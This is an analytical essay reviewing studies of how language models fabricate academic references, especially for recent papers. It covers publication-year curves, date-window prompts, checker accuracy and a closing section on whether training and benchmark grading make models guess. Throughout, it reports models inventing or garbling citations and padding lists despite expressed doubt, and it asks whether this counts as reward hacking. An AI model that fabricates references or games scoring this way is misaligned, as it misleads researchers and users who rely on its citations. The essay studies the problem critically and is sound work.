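The theorem divides by the number of appearances, not the number of papers, so it does not imply that the model will get at least 40% of such references wrong. If the other 600 papers appear twice each, there are 400 + 1,200 = 1,600 appearances, and the once-seen share is 400/1,600 = 25%. If they appear five times each, it is 400/3,400, or about 12%.

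The 25% figure means that another mention of a paper from that quarter would have roughly a one-in-four chance of being about a paper missing from the training text. An ideal calibrated base model, asked about papers in the same proportions, would then be wrong about 25% of the time.

However, the theorem guarantees no useful minimum here. With 1,600 examples, the sampling term is about 1.98, so the bound is far below zero. Getting that term below 0.25 would take about 190,000 examples. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstention, in which the corresponding term is only 7/√N, or 17.5 percentage points in this example. That leaves a minimum of 7.5% before subtracting miscalibration.

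The theorem also doesn't imply that the model will get the 400 once-seen papers wrong. The ideal model would get them all right. A real one probably would not, given that the small models in the planted-facts experiment needed hundreds of appearances, but that limit comes from how neural networks learn, not from the theorem. The theorem also has little bearing on a request for five recent papers on a topic. Such a request has many correct answers, so a model could meet it with the few recent papers it has learned well, if there are enough of them.

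It is also doubtful that as many as 400 of the 1,000 papers would appear only once. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to appear several times, because authors and institutions publicise their work. The exception they suggest is papers published within about the last day, not the last quarter. In their *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues also expect only a small share of publications to appear just once. They suggest fabricated references may instead come from a weakness of the model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text would. This explanation fits Niimi's results better than the bound does. Most of GPT-4.1's errors were in references to real papers, many with hundreds of citations, which almost certainly appeared more than once in its training data.

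## Fabrication by publication year: 331,809 references from thirteen models

Niimi's hundred references are too few to sort by year. Xu and colleagues collected 331,809 from thirteen models released between December 2024 and September 2025. They found that the later the year on a reference, the more likely it was to be fabricated. However, they did not ask for recent work, and the models chose the years themselves, so the result is limited as evidence of why this happens.

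### The requests and the checks

The experiment covered 40 fields of computer science. For each field, Xu and colleagues named a "representative paper" and asked for exactly 10, 20 or 30 related references, repeating each size of request until they had asked for 120 references in total at that size. They did this twice, once with web search and step-by-step reasoning on and once with both off.

The prompt ruled out explanations, apologies and empty answers, so a model could not decline to give references without disobeying it. It also called for "realistic and credible" references, which a model might interpret as allowing merely plausible ones.

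About 9% of the answers were not in the required format. The rest contained 331,809 references. A program looked for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web and accepted the reference if it found a close enough match. By this test, 50.3% of the references were fabricated.

The program ignored authors, years and journals, so it passed references with errors in those details if the title was right, and rejected references to real papers if the title was badly wrong. When Xu and colleagues ran the same program on published papers, it flagged "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", a garbled version of a real paper's much longer title. Of the 739 references in published papers that they confirmed as invalid, 136 were to real works with wrong details. Some of the models' "fabricated" references are probably also to real works.

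Xu and colleagues also checked 400 accepted and 400 rejected references by hand. All the accepted ones were real, and the program was right about 392 of the rejected ones. The other eight, or 2%, were real. Four of them weren't papers, three were poorly indexed and one came from outside the field. The false positive rate, which is the share of real references that the program rejected, is also about 2% here because the program accepted and rejected nearly equal numbers of references.

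### Differences between models and fields

The share of fabricated references ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

| Model | Released | Fabricated, overall | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.3% | 21.2% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
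| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.5% | 23.8% | 23.2% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 41.9% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.8% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% | 42.5% | 59.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (21B) | June 2025 | 71.9% | 75.8% | 68.1% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | April 2025 | 78.6% | 75.8% | 94.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% | 80.3% | 79.7% |
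| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 94.9% | 95.3% | 94.6% |

Some of the worst results come from small models, which have less room to store references. UI-TARS has 7 billion parameters and this version of ERNIE has 21 billion. All thirteen models are more than a year old, and current ones would probably do better.

Fabrication rates varied almost as much between fields as between models. Averaged over the models, the rate was 28.8% in computational linguistics and 80.2% in digital libraries. DeepSeek fabricated 2.6% of its references in computer vision but 52.5% in the catch-all category for other computer science. Claude Sonnet 4, the third-best model overall, fabricated 97.2% in digital libraries. Thin coverage of some fields may explain part of this variation, whereas computer vision has many famous papers. But the prompt also included a different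 representative paper for each field, and this affected the rates.

### What the yearly rate measures

Among references dated 2000, 27.61% were fabricated. Xu and colleagues describe a steady rise from there to 98.75% among references dated 2025.

It is tempting to read this as the chance that a model fails when someone asks for a paper from a given year. It isn't that, because nobody asked for any particular year. A paper that doesn't exist has no true publication date either, so the only year available is the one the model wrote. If F is the number of fabricated references that carry a given year and V is the number of real ones, then

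rate for that year = F / (F + V)

The rate can rise because F goes up or because V goes down. Suppose the models write 79 fabricated references for every year. If they also write 79 real ones for an early year, the rate for that year is 79/158, or 50%. If they write only one real reference for a later year, the rate is 79/80, or 98.75%. The number of fabricated references is the same for both years, so the entire increase comes from the drop in real ones.

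The rate also rises from 50% to 98.75% if V stays at 79 while F grows from 79 to 6,241. In that case, the models cite as many real papers as before but put the later date on far more of their fabricated references.

Xu and colleagues also fitted an exponential curve, which grows by the same percentage each year, to F, the yearly count of fabricated references. The curve had an R² of 0.94, meaning that it accounted for 94% of the variation in F. So F was not constant, and a shortage of real papers can't fully explain the rise in the rate. Other steeply rising curves might fit 26 yearly counts about as well, so I would not make much of the word "exponential".

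The count, F, is also ambiguous on its own, so readers need both the count and the rate. If a model wrote twice as many references for 2020 as for 2010 and fabricated the same share of each, F would double even though the 2020 references were no less reliable.

What Xu and colleagues report about V makes it possible to go a little further. The number of real references was fairly even from 2000 to 2014, rose from 2015 to 2020, and then fell. Combined with a steady rise in the rate, this gives three periods:

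- From 2000 to 2014, V barely changed, so the rate rose because F did.
- From 2015 to 2020, V rose and the rate kept rising, so F must have grown faster than V.
- After 2020, V fell while F continued to grow, and both pushed the rate up.

The curve looks like a direct effect of missing knowledge only in the last period. No model's training ended anywhere near 2010, and papers from that year have had plenty of time to collect citations, so the earlier rise is better explained by how models date the references they fabricate. Because reference lists in the training text contain a lot of recent work, a fabricated reference that imitates them will tend to have a recent year.

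Among references dated 2000, the models produced about 38 fabricated ones for every 100 real ones. Among those dated 2025, they produced 7,900 for every 100.

### Pooling models with different cutoffs

The curve combines all thirteen models. Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, so that model cannot have learned any paper from 2025. The models from September 2025 may have learned some from the first months of that year. The 2025 figure therefore mixes papers absent from the training text with papers thinly covered in it. The combined curve would also climb gradually even if each model's fabrication rate jumped at its own training cutoff.

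Pooling the models could even produce a rise in the fabrication rate that no single model shows. Suppose model A fabricates 10% of its references for every publication year and model B fabricates 90%. If A writes 90 of the 100 references dated 2000 and B writes 10, the combined rate is 18%. If the proportions are reversed for 2025, it is 82%. The combined rate rises because B writes a larger share of the recent references, even though neither model's own rate changes.

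Differences between models can't account for the whole curve. If each model's rate were constant across years, the combined rate, which is a weighted average of the individual rates, could never exceed Hunyuan's 94.93%. The rate for 2025 is higher than that, so at least one model must fabricate more among references dated 2025 than it does overall. Differences between models could still explain a good part of the climb up to that point.

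### The paper named in the prompt

The representative papers, the real references that the models gave most often in each field, are a more awkward problem. Xu and colleagues treat them as evidence of what the models remember best. Many fit that reading, such as Claude Shannon's "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in information theory, but others do not. In programming languages, the most frequent real reference was *Dato* (2025), on a way of programming specialised chips, with 168 appearances. In human-computer interaction, it was *AttenTrack* (Lin and Liu, 2025), on inferring phone users' attention from how they respond to notifications, with 130.

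Both are preprints from September 2025. Ten of the thirteen models were released before that month, so they can't have learned either paper in training. These were almost certainly the representative papers in the prompt, and the models copied their titles from it, though a model that actually ran a web search could also have found them. Xu and colleagues saw a related effect in Grok 4 Fast. All of its references in artificial intelligence were fabricated, and most combined parts of the example papers in the prompt.

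Copied titles probably did not lower the 2025 fabrication rate much, because only one reference in 80 was real. Excluding them would, if anything, bring the rate closer to 100%.

The bigger concern is that a model asked for work related to a very new paper, one it has never seen, may both fabricate more and date its references closer to the present, while a classic may have the opposite effect. Some of the association between recent dates and fabrication would then come from the choice of examples, even if models recalled papers from every year equally well. One could test this by prompting models with an old example and a new one from the same field. Until someone does, I would treat the size of the increase as uncertain, though probably not its direction.

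### New papers that the checker could not find

Databases take time to list new papers, so the program may have rejected some real references from 2025. The manual check found only three poorly indexed works among 400 rejected references, but that sample covered all years, so the error rate for 2025 alone could be higher.

The program would have to wrongly reject real references much more often to change the result substantially. Of every 80 references dated 2025, it rejected 79. If a tenth of those 79 were real, the fabrication rate would fall from 98.75% to about 89%. For the rate to fall to 50%, about half of them would have to be real. The models' age also makes wrong rejections less likely, because the newest papers are the hardest to find, and a model can't remember a paper that came out after its training.

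Badly garbled titles are harder to rule out. Niimi found that GPT-4.1's titles were less accurate for less-cited papers, and papers from 2025 have had little time to be cited. Some of the rejected references may therefore be failed attempts to cite real papers.

### A fixed number of references

The prompt required a set number of references, so a model that could correctly cite only six suitable papers had to supply at least four more. The fabrication rates are therefore probably higher than they would be for an open question, where the model can give a short list or none.

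The share of fabricated references barely changed with the length of the list. Averaged over the thirteen models, it was 53.3% for requests of 10 references, 53.1% for 20 and 53.7% for 30. GPT-5 was the main exception, at 44%, 60% and 57%. This is some evidence against the idea that models start inventing when they run out of papers they know, since the share would then rise with the length of the list. The results don't show that demanding a set number of references is harmless, because every request did so and none was for fewer than ten.

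### Web search

Switching on search and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. The average rate went from 52.7% to 54.8%, and nine of the thirteen models moved by less than one percentage point. ERNIE improved by almost 8 points, while GPT-5 got worse by 16.

A model that had looked up its references should have changed more than that. Xu and colleagues accessed all the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and caution that its settings may not activate the developers' own search tools. The simplest explanation for the nine models that hardly changed is that they did little or no searching. UI-TARS seems to have got much worse, but the overall figure implies that only about 15% of its usable references came from runs with search on, so most of those runs must have failed to produce a readable list.

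Search can also fail when it runs. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that models with web access still fabricate references. The comparison by Xu and colleagues provides little evidence of how much working search helps. Its effect on references to papers published after the cutoff needs a separate test.

### Real references come back

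Each request ran four to twelve times, and real references tended to recur more than fabricated ones for all thirteen models. DeepSeek's consistency score was 0.58 for real references and 0.23 for fabricated ones. GPT-5's scores were 0.51 and 0.04, and Phi-4's were 0.19 and 0.01.

Asking the same question several times is therefore a simple way to spot suspicious references, at least with GPT-5, which almost never repeated a fabricated one. It works less well with DeepSeek, and a title copied from the prompt would also recur.

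Repetition also affects the yearly curve, because Xu and colleagues count a reference every time it appears. Suppose a model runs ten times, and each run includes the same classic from 2000 and one new fabricated reference dated 2000. The fabrication rate is 50% (10 of 20) if every appearance counts, but 91% (10 of 11) if each title counts only once. The rate for 2025 is already 98.75% and can barely rise, so a curve based on distinct titles would start higher and climb less. Counting appearances is still the right way to judge how far to trust a chatbot's list, but it makes models' knowledge of older literature look broader than it is, because they repeat famous old papers.

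### Beyond computer science

All 40 fields are in computer science, where researchers post many papers as free preprints and often cite work only a year or two old. The free copies should help a model learn new papers, but the frequent citation of recent work should also make it more likely to put recent dates on invented ones. Both effects would probably be weaker in a field with slower publication and more paywalls, so the curve there could be steeper or flatter.

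## Asking for recent or foundational work: a comparison of ten models

Xu and colleagues let the models choose the publication years of the papers they cited, so their results cannot show what happens when a user asks for recent work. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Naser asked ten models without search tools for foundational papers and, separately, for recent papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, biomedicine, climate science and artificial intelligence. Each model answered both requests three times per topic.

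A program then searched for each reference in three bibliographic databases. It found no close match for 74.1% of the references in the recent lists and 55.0% in the foundational lists. All ten models did worse on recent work, by between 12 percentage points (GPT-5-mini) and 24 (Llama 4 Scout). If the request made no difference, all ten would differ in the same direction about once in 512 tries. The direction of the difference seems reliable, although this figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the models learned from much of the same text.

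### More than one word changed

Both requests came with the same instructions to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers "you are confident exist". A model that is confident of only five papers cannot follow both instructions.

The foundational request was for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, and the recent one was for "the most significant recent advances (2020–2025)". The experiment therefore partly tests the effect of an explicit year limit. It also shares a problem with the comparison of mental disorders by Linardon and colleagues, because a topic such as post-tensioned timber connections, one of those used, has fewer papers from those six years than from all years.

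The range also includes papers from 2020 and 2021, which had years to collect citations before most of these models' training ended. Asking only for papers from the last few months before a model's cutoff would probably have produced a larger gap.

Naser attributes the gap to training text, in which foundational papers appear often and recent ones rarely or never. Differences between fields fit this explanation. In artificial intelligence, where much of the literature is free online, 26.6% of references were unmatched, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, where much of the literature is behind paywalls. The references that did match also tended to be heavily cited, with a median citation count of 359 to 1,132 depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for typical papers in these fields.

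If coverage is the cause, the gap should be smaller in artificial intelligence, because many of that field's most famous papers date from after 2020. Comparing the gap across the four fields would test this.

### Two rates that are both above the average

Across all ten models, 29,028 of 69,557 references (41.7%) had no close match. That is lower than the separate rates for the two kinds of request, 55.0% and 74.1%, but a combined rate has to lie between them. The figures must cover different references or count them differently.

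Another prompt in Naser's appendix, in which the model selects five papers from a list of real ones, may explain why the combined rate is lower than the other two. If the total of 69,557 includes these selections, they would lower the combined rate, while the two higher rates would cover only the lists that models wrote from memory.

The paper's significance test fits this explanation. Naser reports a Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two things are associated, of 0.115 for the effect of the request. For two groups of equal size,

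V = gap / (2 × √(p × (1 − p)))

where p is the combined unmatched rate. With p = 0.417, the gap comes out at about 11 points, not 19. The accompanying chi-squared value implies that the test used all 69,557 references. An 11-point gap is what one would expect if about 59% of the references came from memory and the type of request made no difference to the rest.

The remaining 41% would be about 28,000 references. Ten models selecting five papers for each of 101 topics, three times under each of the two requests, would produce 30,300. These figures are close, but the difference would mean that about 8% of the selected papers failed the check, which is rather high for papers the models only had to copy.

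This explanation is a reconstruction from the published figures and could be wrong. The two higher rates may instead count each distinct title once, which would raise both because invented titles seldom recur. Under either explanation the recent lists did worse, but 74.1% is not a reliable estimate of how often a model fails when someone asks for recent papers.

### Invented papers or garbled ones

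The program gave each reference a similarity score from 0 to 100 against its closest database record and accepted scores of 80 or more. Naser classed unmatched references with scores from 65 to 79 as probably real works with wrong details. They made up 58.3% of the unmatched references, while only 6.0% scored below 30 and resembled nothing in the databases. Accepting scores of 65 or more changes the results a great deal:

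| Model | Unmatched, strict threshold | Unmatched, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
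| All ten | 41.7% | 17.4% |

Naser gives the looser rates by model but not by type of request, so it is uncertain whether the gap would remain under them. If the same share of unmatched references were garbled in both kinds of list, the rates would fall to about 31% for recent work and 23% for foundational work, and the gap would shrink from 19 points to 8.

Assuming equal numbers of references, the gap in invented papers would disappear if 64% of the unmatched references in the recent lists were garbled versions of real papers, against 51% in the foundational lists. A difference of that size is quite possible, because a model may get a paper's subject right but its title wrong if the paper appeared only a few times in its training data. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models give less accurate references to recent work, but it is weaker evidence that they invent more papers.

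The looser threshold can produce false matches, because an invented title made of common phrases can resemble a real one by chance. Naser also reports that further checking confirmed only about 10% of the unmatched references as true citations. The 10% may exclude references with serious errors, but it is a reason not to take 58.3% too literally.

GPT-5-mini had the lowest unmatched rate at both thresholds. It also gave 3,555 references, while most of the other models gave between 7,000 and 9,000. Naser suggests that its training may have taught it to cite only when confident. Even so, its lists of recent work were worse than its lists of foundational work.

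### Why the ages barely differ

Matched references were 11.71 years old on average, and unmatched ones were 10.47. If you picked one of each at random, the unmatched one would have the later date about 62% of the time. This difference looks very mild compared with the steep rise by year that Xu and colleagues found.

The two results are compatible. If fabrication rises steeply only among the newest references, and the sample also contains many classics from the 1980s and 1990s, the average ages will differ little.

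The difference of 1.24 years is also weak evidence about whether a reference's age matters once the request is fixed, because half of the requests limited the models to 2020–2025. Suppose that references averaged 3 years old in the recent lists and 19 in the foundational lists. With an 11-point gap between the lists in the share of unmatched references, about 57% of the unmatched references and 45% of the matched ones would come from the recent lists. That alone would make the unmatched references nearly two years younger on average, which is more than the actual difference.

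If the total includes papers selected from supplied lists, the comparison is even less informative, because the ages of those papers depend partly on what Naser put in the lists.

### A control that forbade references

Naser also had each model explain every topic without giving references. In 3,030 such answers, the program found no formal references. Naser concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication, and that models have no inherent tendency to produce it.

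The control is too strict to support this. Its prompts included an instruction not to "cite specific papers, authors, or references", so it shows that models can obey a ban. A fairer control would be to request an explanation without mentioning references, as most users do.

Leaving out references may also shift errors into the text itself. In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) compared 36 academic-style documents from four chatbots. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while unconstrained prompts more often led to unsupported claims. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that an answer without references is accurate.

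### What "recent" means without a calendar

Naser's prompt specified the years. Most people who ask for recent papers probably don't, and a language model can get the current date only from text that arrives with the request or from what it learned in training.

Software often adds the date to the prompt without the user seeing it. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined chat templates, the code that arranges a conversation into the text a model reads. The templates of many open models insert the current date. The researchers gave six models questions unrelated to the date, such as maths problems and programming tasks, and repeated them under different dates between 2024 and 2026. Changing the date typically switched 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although overall scores moved by only about 2 points.

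A request for recent papers depends on the date far more than a maths problem does, so the effect could be larger for such requests. It would also be hard to detect afterwards, because readers of a citation experiment often cannot tell what date, if any, the model received. Zahran and colleagues found that none of 16 accepted papers that used a model with such a template stated the date, though 13 named the type of processor.

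A model that isn't given the date relies on its training to estimate it. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* found that models fine-tuned on example conversations place the current year within about a year of the end of their training data. The example conversations largely determine the answer. When the researchers added 200 to every year in one small model's fine-tuning examples, the model gave the current year as 2223.

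Suppose a model's training data ends in 2023 and someone asks it for recent papers in 2026. If nothing tells the model the date, it will probably try to cite papers from about 2021 to 2023, which its training data covers at least partly. If the software supplies the date, "recent" will refer to years the data doesn't cover at all. Supplying the date would then help the model interpret the request correctly but make its references less accurate. This is a conjecture, since neither study asked for references.

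Stating the date also changes only part of a model's behaviour. A second test in the study of the current year checked whether a model continued phrases such as "In 2022 there" with a past or a present verb. The year at which the verb changes shows where the model implicitly places the present. The researchers fine-tuned a small model to use a year given in its instructions, then tried 351 years. The model named the correct current year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs changed at that year only 1.7% of the time.

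As with Vietnam's provinces, a model may have learned newer information than it gives in its answers. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) asked Llama 2 questions whose answers change over the years. The model's answers matched 2019 best, although its training data ran to September 2022. Fine-tuning on answers from 2022 improved its score for that year by up to 62%, even when the questions gave no date. Zhao and colleagues had chosen examples that the model already had some chance of getting right, so it had probably learned much of the newer information before fine-tuning.

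In another part of *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, the researchers asked models for the latest instance of 18 recurring events and titles, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Two base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff 4% of the time, a real but older answer 81% of the time, and an invented one 15% of the time. The fine-tuned versions refused to answer 54% of the questions and invented only 5% of the answers.

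A model asked for papers from 2020–2025 can't answer with older ones, so if it has memorized too few recent papers, it must either abstain or fabricate some.

### What models cite when nobody asks for recent work

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, asked six models to write sentences with citations, without specifying whether the cited work should be new or old. They took 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2025 and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave the models the sentences on either side, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. The models had to write a replacement sentence that cited the same number of works as the original.

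Models tended to choose older and more famous papers than human authors cited in the same place. The difference in age was largest for contrasting citations, which are made to dispute a work or present it as a competitor to beat. The works that human authors cited this way were 2.25 years old on average, and the models' choices were 1.6 to 3.3 years older.

Contrasting citations often need the latest competing method, so missing recent papers should affect them most. But missing papers may not fully explain the age difference. When Liu and colleagues counted only cited works from before 2024, which all six models could have learned, the difference was still 0.4 to 1.0 years larger for contrasting citations than for other kinds. However, papers from 2022 and 2023 were still less widely cited than older ones, so limited coverage in the training data could also explain some of this.

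The comparison also leaves out every reference that the researchers could not match to a database record. They matched 86.7% of the human authors' references, but only 39.5% to 81.9% of the models', depending on the model. If models tried to cite recent work and got it wrong, excluding those attempts would make the remaining references look older. An audit of 100 unmatched titles from each of two models found that most were fabricated or garbled versions of real titles. For GPT-5.1, 28% were fabricated and 51% were garbled. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 73% were fabricated and 24% were garbled.

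This helps reconcile the result with the year curve from Xu and colleagues, in which fabricated references tended to have recent dates. The references that Liu and colleagues could confirm are mostly ones that models remembered, which tend to be older.

Other evidence suggests that models do not always prefer old work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes large experiments by Algaba and colleagues in which models writing reference lists favoured more recent papers. Models also favour newer passages when they rank text supplied to them. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) changed only the dates attached to passages, and all seven models ranked those with later dates higher. The average year of the top ten results rose by up to 4.78 years.

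The older citations in the conference papers therefore probably reflect what the models could recall more than a general bias toward old work. Asking for recent papers pushes a model away from the references it recalls best. Models can fabricate references without such a request, though, since Liu and colleagues never asked for recent work and many of the references were still wrong. However, their prompt asked for a fixed number of works and told the models to give a "best guess" when uncertain, which left little room to abstain.

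## Requiring papers from a fixed range of years

One way to isolate the effect of asking for recent work is to request the same number of references with and without an instruction to cite only works published between two given years. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, did this with four models and 144 questions, 24 from each of six areas such as medicine, computer science and the humanities.

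A typical question asked what evidence supports a claim. Without a search tool, the models had to write a short academic paragraph and a list of references, each with a title, authors, venue, year and DOI. The plain prompt asked for exactly five references, and a second prompt added a strict window of publication years. All 144 windows ended in 2025, and their median span was five years.

Of three further prompts, the first asked for a survey of several approaches to the topic, with eight references. The second told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, as some commercial writing assistants do. The third combined both of these with the fixed range of years and again asked for eight references.

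### Five references, with and without a window

The window lowered the existence rate of all four models more than either of the other two demands did, except that Qwen did almost as badly on the survey:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 (14B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Window ending in 2025 | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey, eight references | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
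| No claim of memorised documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All combined, eight references | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Claude Sonnet gave five references for each of the 144 questions, or 720 in total, both with and without the window. The rates correspond to these counts:

| Program's label | Without window | With window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | 274 | 86 | −188 |
| Unresolved | 333 | 384 | +51 |
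| Fabricated | 113 | 250 | +137 |

Requiring papers from a fixed range of years cut Sonnet's confirmed papers from about two per question to fewer than one, and GPT-4o's from about 168 in total to 14.

The models almost always followed the date rule. In the window condition, 0.1% to 2.6% of references had a year outside the range, including about 11 of 720 for Sonnet. The models also gave almost exactly the five references requested, averaging 4.99 to 5.01 per question. A model can satisfy both rules without recalling any paper, since it only has to write five entries with suitable years. Zhao and colleagues didn't discard or repeat runs with shorter lists, so the models could have listed fewer than five references.

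### What the unresolved references contain

A program compared each reference with records in two databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each part runs from 0 to 1. The program labelled a reference "existing" if it scored at least 0.85, "unresolved" if it scored between 0.60 and 0.85, and "fabricated" if it scored below 0.60 or had no match. The unresolved group therefore contains both real papers with wrong details or poor database records and invented papers that partly resemble something real.

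Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand. Of the 35 that the program had left unresolved, 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 remained undecided. The program's other labels were mostly correct. Of the 32 references it had labeled "existing", 31 were real, and of the 33 it had labeled "fabricated", 29 were fabricated.

If Sonnet's unresolved references split in the same proportions, it gave about 312 real papers without the window and 130 with it, while its fabricated references rose from about 265 to 425. Its existence rate would fall from 43% to 18%. These estimates are rough because the hand-checked sample is small and mixes models and prompts, but the fall remains large.

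The scoring formula may also exaggerate the effect of a window. If a model changes a real paper's year from 2012 to 2022 to satisfy the prompt, the reference scores exactly 0.85 even when every other detail matches perfectly, and any further mismatch makes it unresolved. Some of Sonnet's lost matches could therefore be real papers with false dates. They are probably a minority, because the unresolved group grew by only 51 references while the fabricated group grew by 137, though there could be more of them if other references moved out of the unresolved group.

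### Papers the models could have learned

Much of each window came before the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI gives October 2023 as GPT-4o's cutoff, which leaves a little over half of a 2021–2025 window before it. A model could have met the request with papers from 2021 and 2022 alone.

If GPT-4o had spread its references evenly over those five years, and those dated before its cutoff had been as reliable as its undated ones, its existence rate would have fallen from 23.5% to about 13%, or 93 papers out of 720. The actual number was 14. The absence of later papers could explain the whole fall only if about 92% of the references were dated after the cutoff. The paper gives no breakdown by year, so this can't be ruled out, but the five-year window didn't require so many late dates.

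Thin coverage better explains the rest. Without a date range, a model can cite the famous older papers it recalls best. The date range rules those out and leaves fewer papers to choose from on each topic, a problem that also complicated the comparison of mental disorders.

The experiment lacks a control with an older window, such as 2006 to 2010, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall comes from recency and how much from restricting dates at all. A model that remembers a paper but not its year could make errors under an older window too.

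### Asking for eight references

Sonnet gave 547 confirmed papers out of 1,152 references with the survey prompt, compared with 274 out of 720 with the plain one. So it hadn't run out of real papers when it answered the plain prompt, yet it gave many references that the program could not confirm. Fabrication therefore doesn't require a model to run out of papers it knows, which fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that the fabricated share hardly changed between lists of 10 and 30.

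With a window, there seem to have been far fewer papers left to find. When the combined prompt demanded three extra references per question, Sonnet wrote about 376 more references than under the window alone, but only about 30 more were confirmed. This comparison is imperfect because the combined prompt also included the survey format and the instruction about memorised documents.

Smaller models behaved differently. Qwen's confirmed papers fell from about 65 to 21 when it wrote a survey, even though it gave more references. The survey format must also have changed which papers Qwen tried to cite, because adding wrong references to a list would not reduce the number of right ones.

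### Newer models

These models are old, and newer ones do better on requests that don't specify a range of years. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and other details of 1,000 papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. The model had no search tool and was run at two settings for how much it reasons before answering. A program confirmed 78.3% of the references at the low setting and 84.8% at the high one.

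GPT-5.5 still almost never gave a shorter list. It supplied 39,986 of the 40,000 references requested, and all 14 missing ones were from a single response. It did this despite expressing doubt. OpenAI provides summaries of the model's reasoning, and at the high setting 99% of the longest summaries mentioned uncertainty or avoided assuming that details were accurate. But papers whose summaries expressed more caution didn't consistently get better references.

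Models can also fabricate more references per answer as they become more accurate. *ResearchMath-14K* compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors on research-level mathematics, without internet access. The newer models cited far more, and they fabricated more references per answer in all four pairs, several times as many in three.

None of these tests required papers from a fixed range of recent years. The papers that Mobini and colleagues used date from 1999 to 2021, and Topaz and colleagues report no results by publication year. Current models would probably confirm more papers than GPT-4o's 14 out of 720, since their training data covers more of the period, but they could have the same difficulty with a range ending in 2026.

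### Why grading rewards a guess

The grading argument by Kalai and colleagues, mentioned earlier, gives one reason why Sonnet filled its lists even when it had few real papers to include.

Suppose a test asks for five papers from the past year and gives one point for each correct reference. A model can recall two, and any reference it makes up has a 1% chance of matching a real paper. If it stops after two, it scores 2. If it fills the list, its average score is

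2 + 3 × 0.01 = 2.03

The gain is tiny, but wrong references carry no penalty. If each one lost a point, filling the list would score an average of 2 + 3 × (0.01 − 0.99) = −0.94, much worse than stopping.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, abstaining is never the best response. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way. They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then gains by answering only if

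p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which is the same as p > t

At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points.

The incentive is much stronger when the grader doesn't look up the references. An invented paper then scores as much as a real one, and the model with two real papers gets 5 by filling its list. This goes beyond the original argument, which assumes that the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

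The argument shows that common scoring methods favour guessing, but not that these methods caused models to invent references. None of the ten benchmarks tests whether models can cite recent papers.

### Does training make models invent references?

The closest test of this is Naboulsi's *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026). Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to represent. Naboulsi gave 900 questions about legal cases, scientific papers and medical papers to twelve versions of open models from the Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 families. These included base models and versions from three successive stages of further training. The first stage teaches a model to imitate example answers, and the later two reward preferred or correct answers.

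On questions about obscure but real works, 4.8% of the base models' answers contained a fabricated reference, compared with 56.7% at the final stage. Most of the rise occurred by the end of the imitation stage. If rewards for guessing were the main cause, the later stages would probably have contributed more. Base models also rarely cited anything, so part of the rise reflects models learning to give references at all.

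Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most steeply for obscure works, where models are most prone to guess. It didn't rise significantly faster for these than for well-known works.

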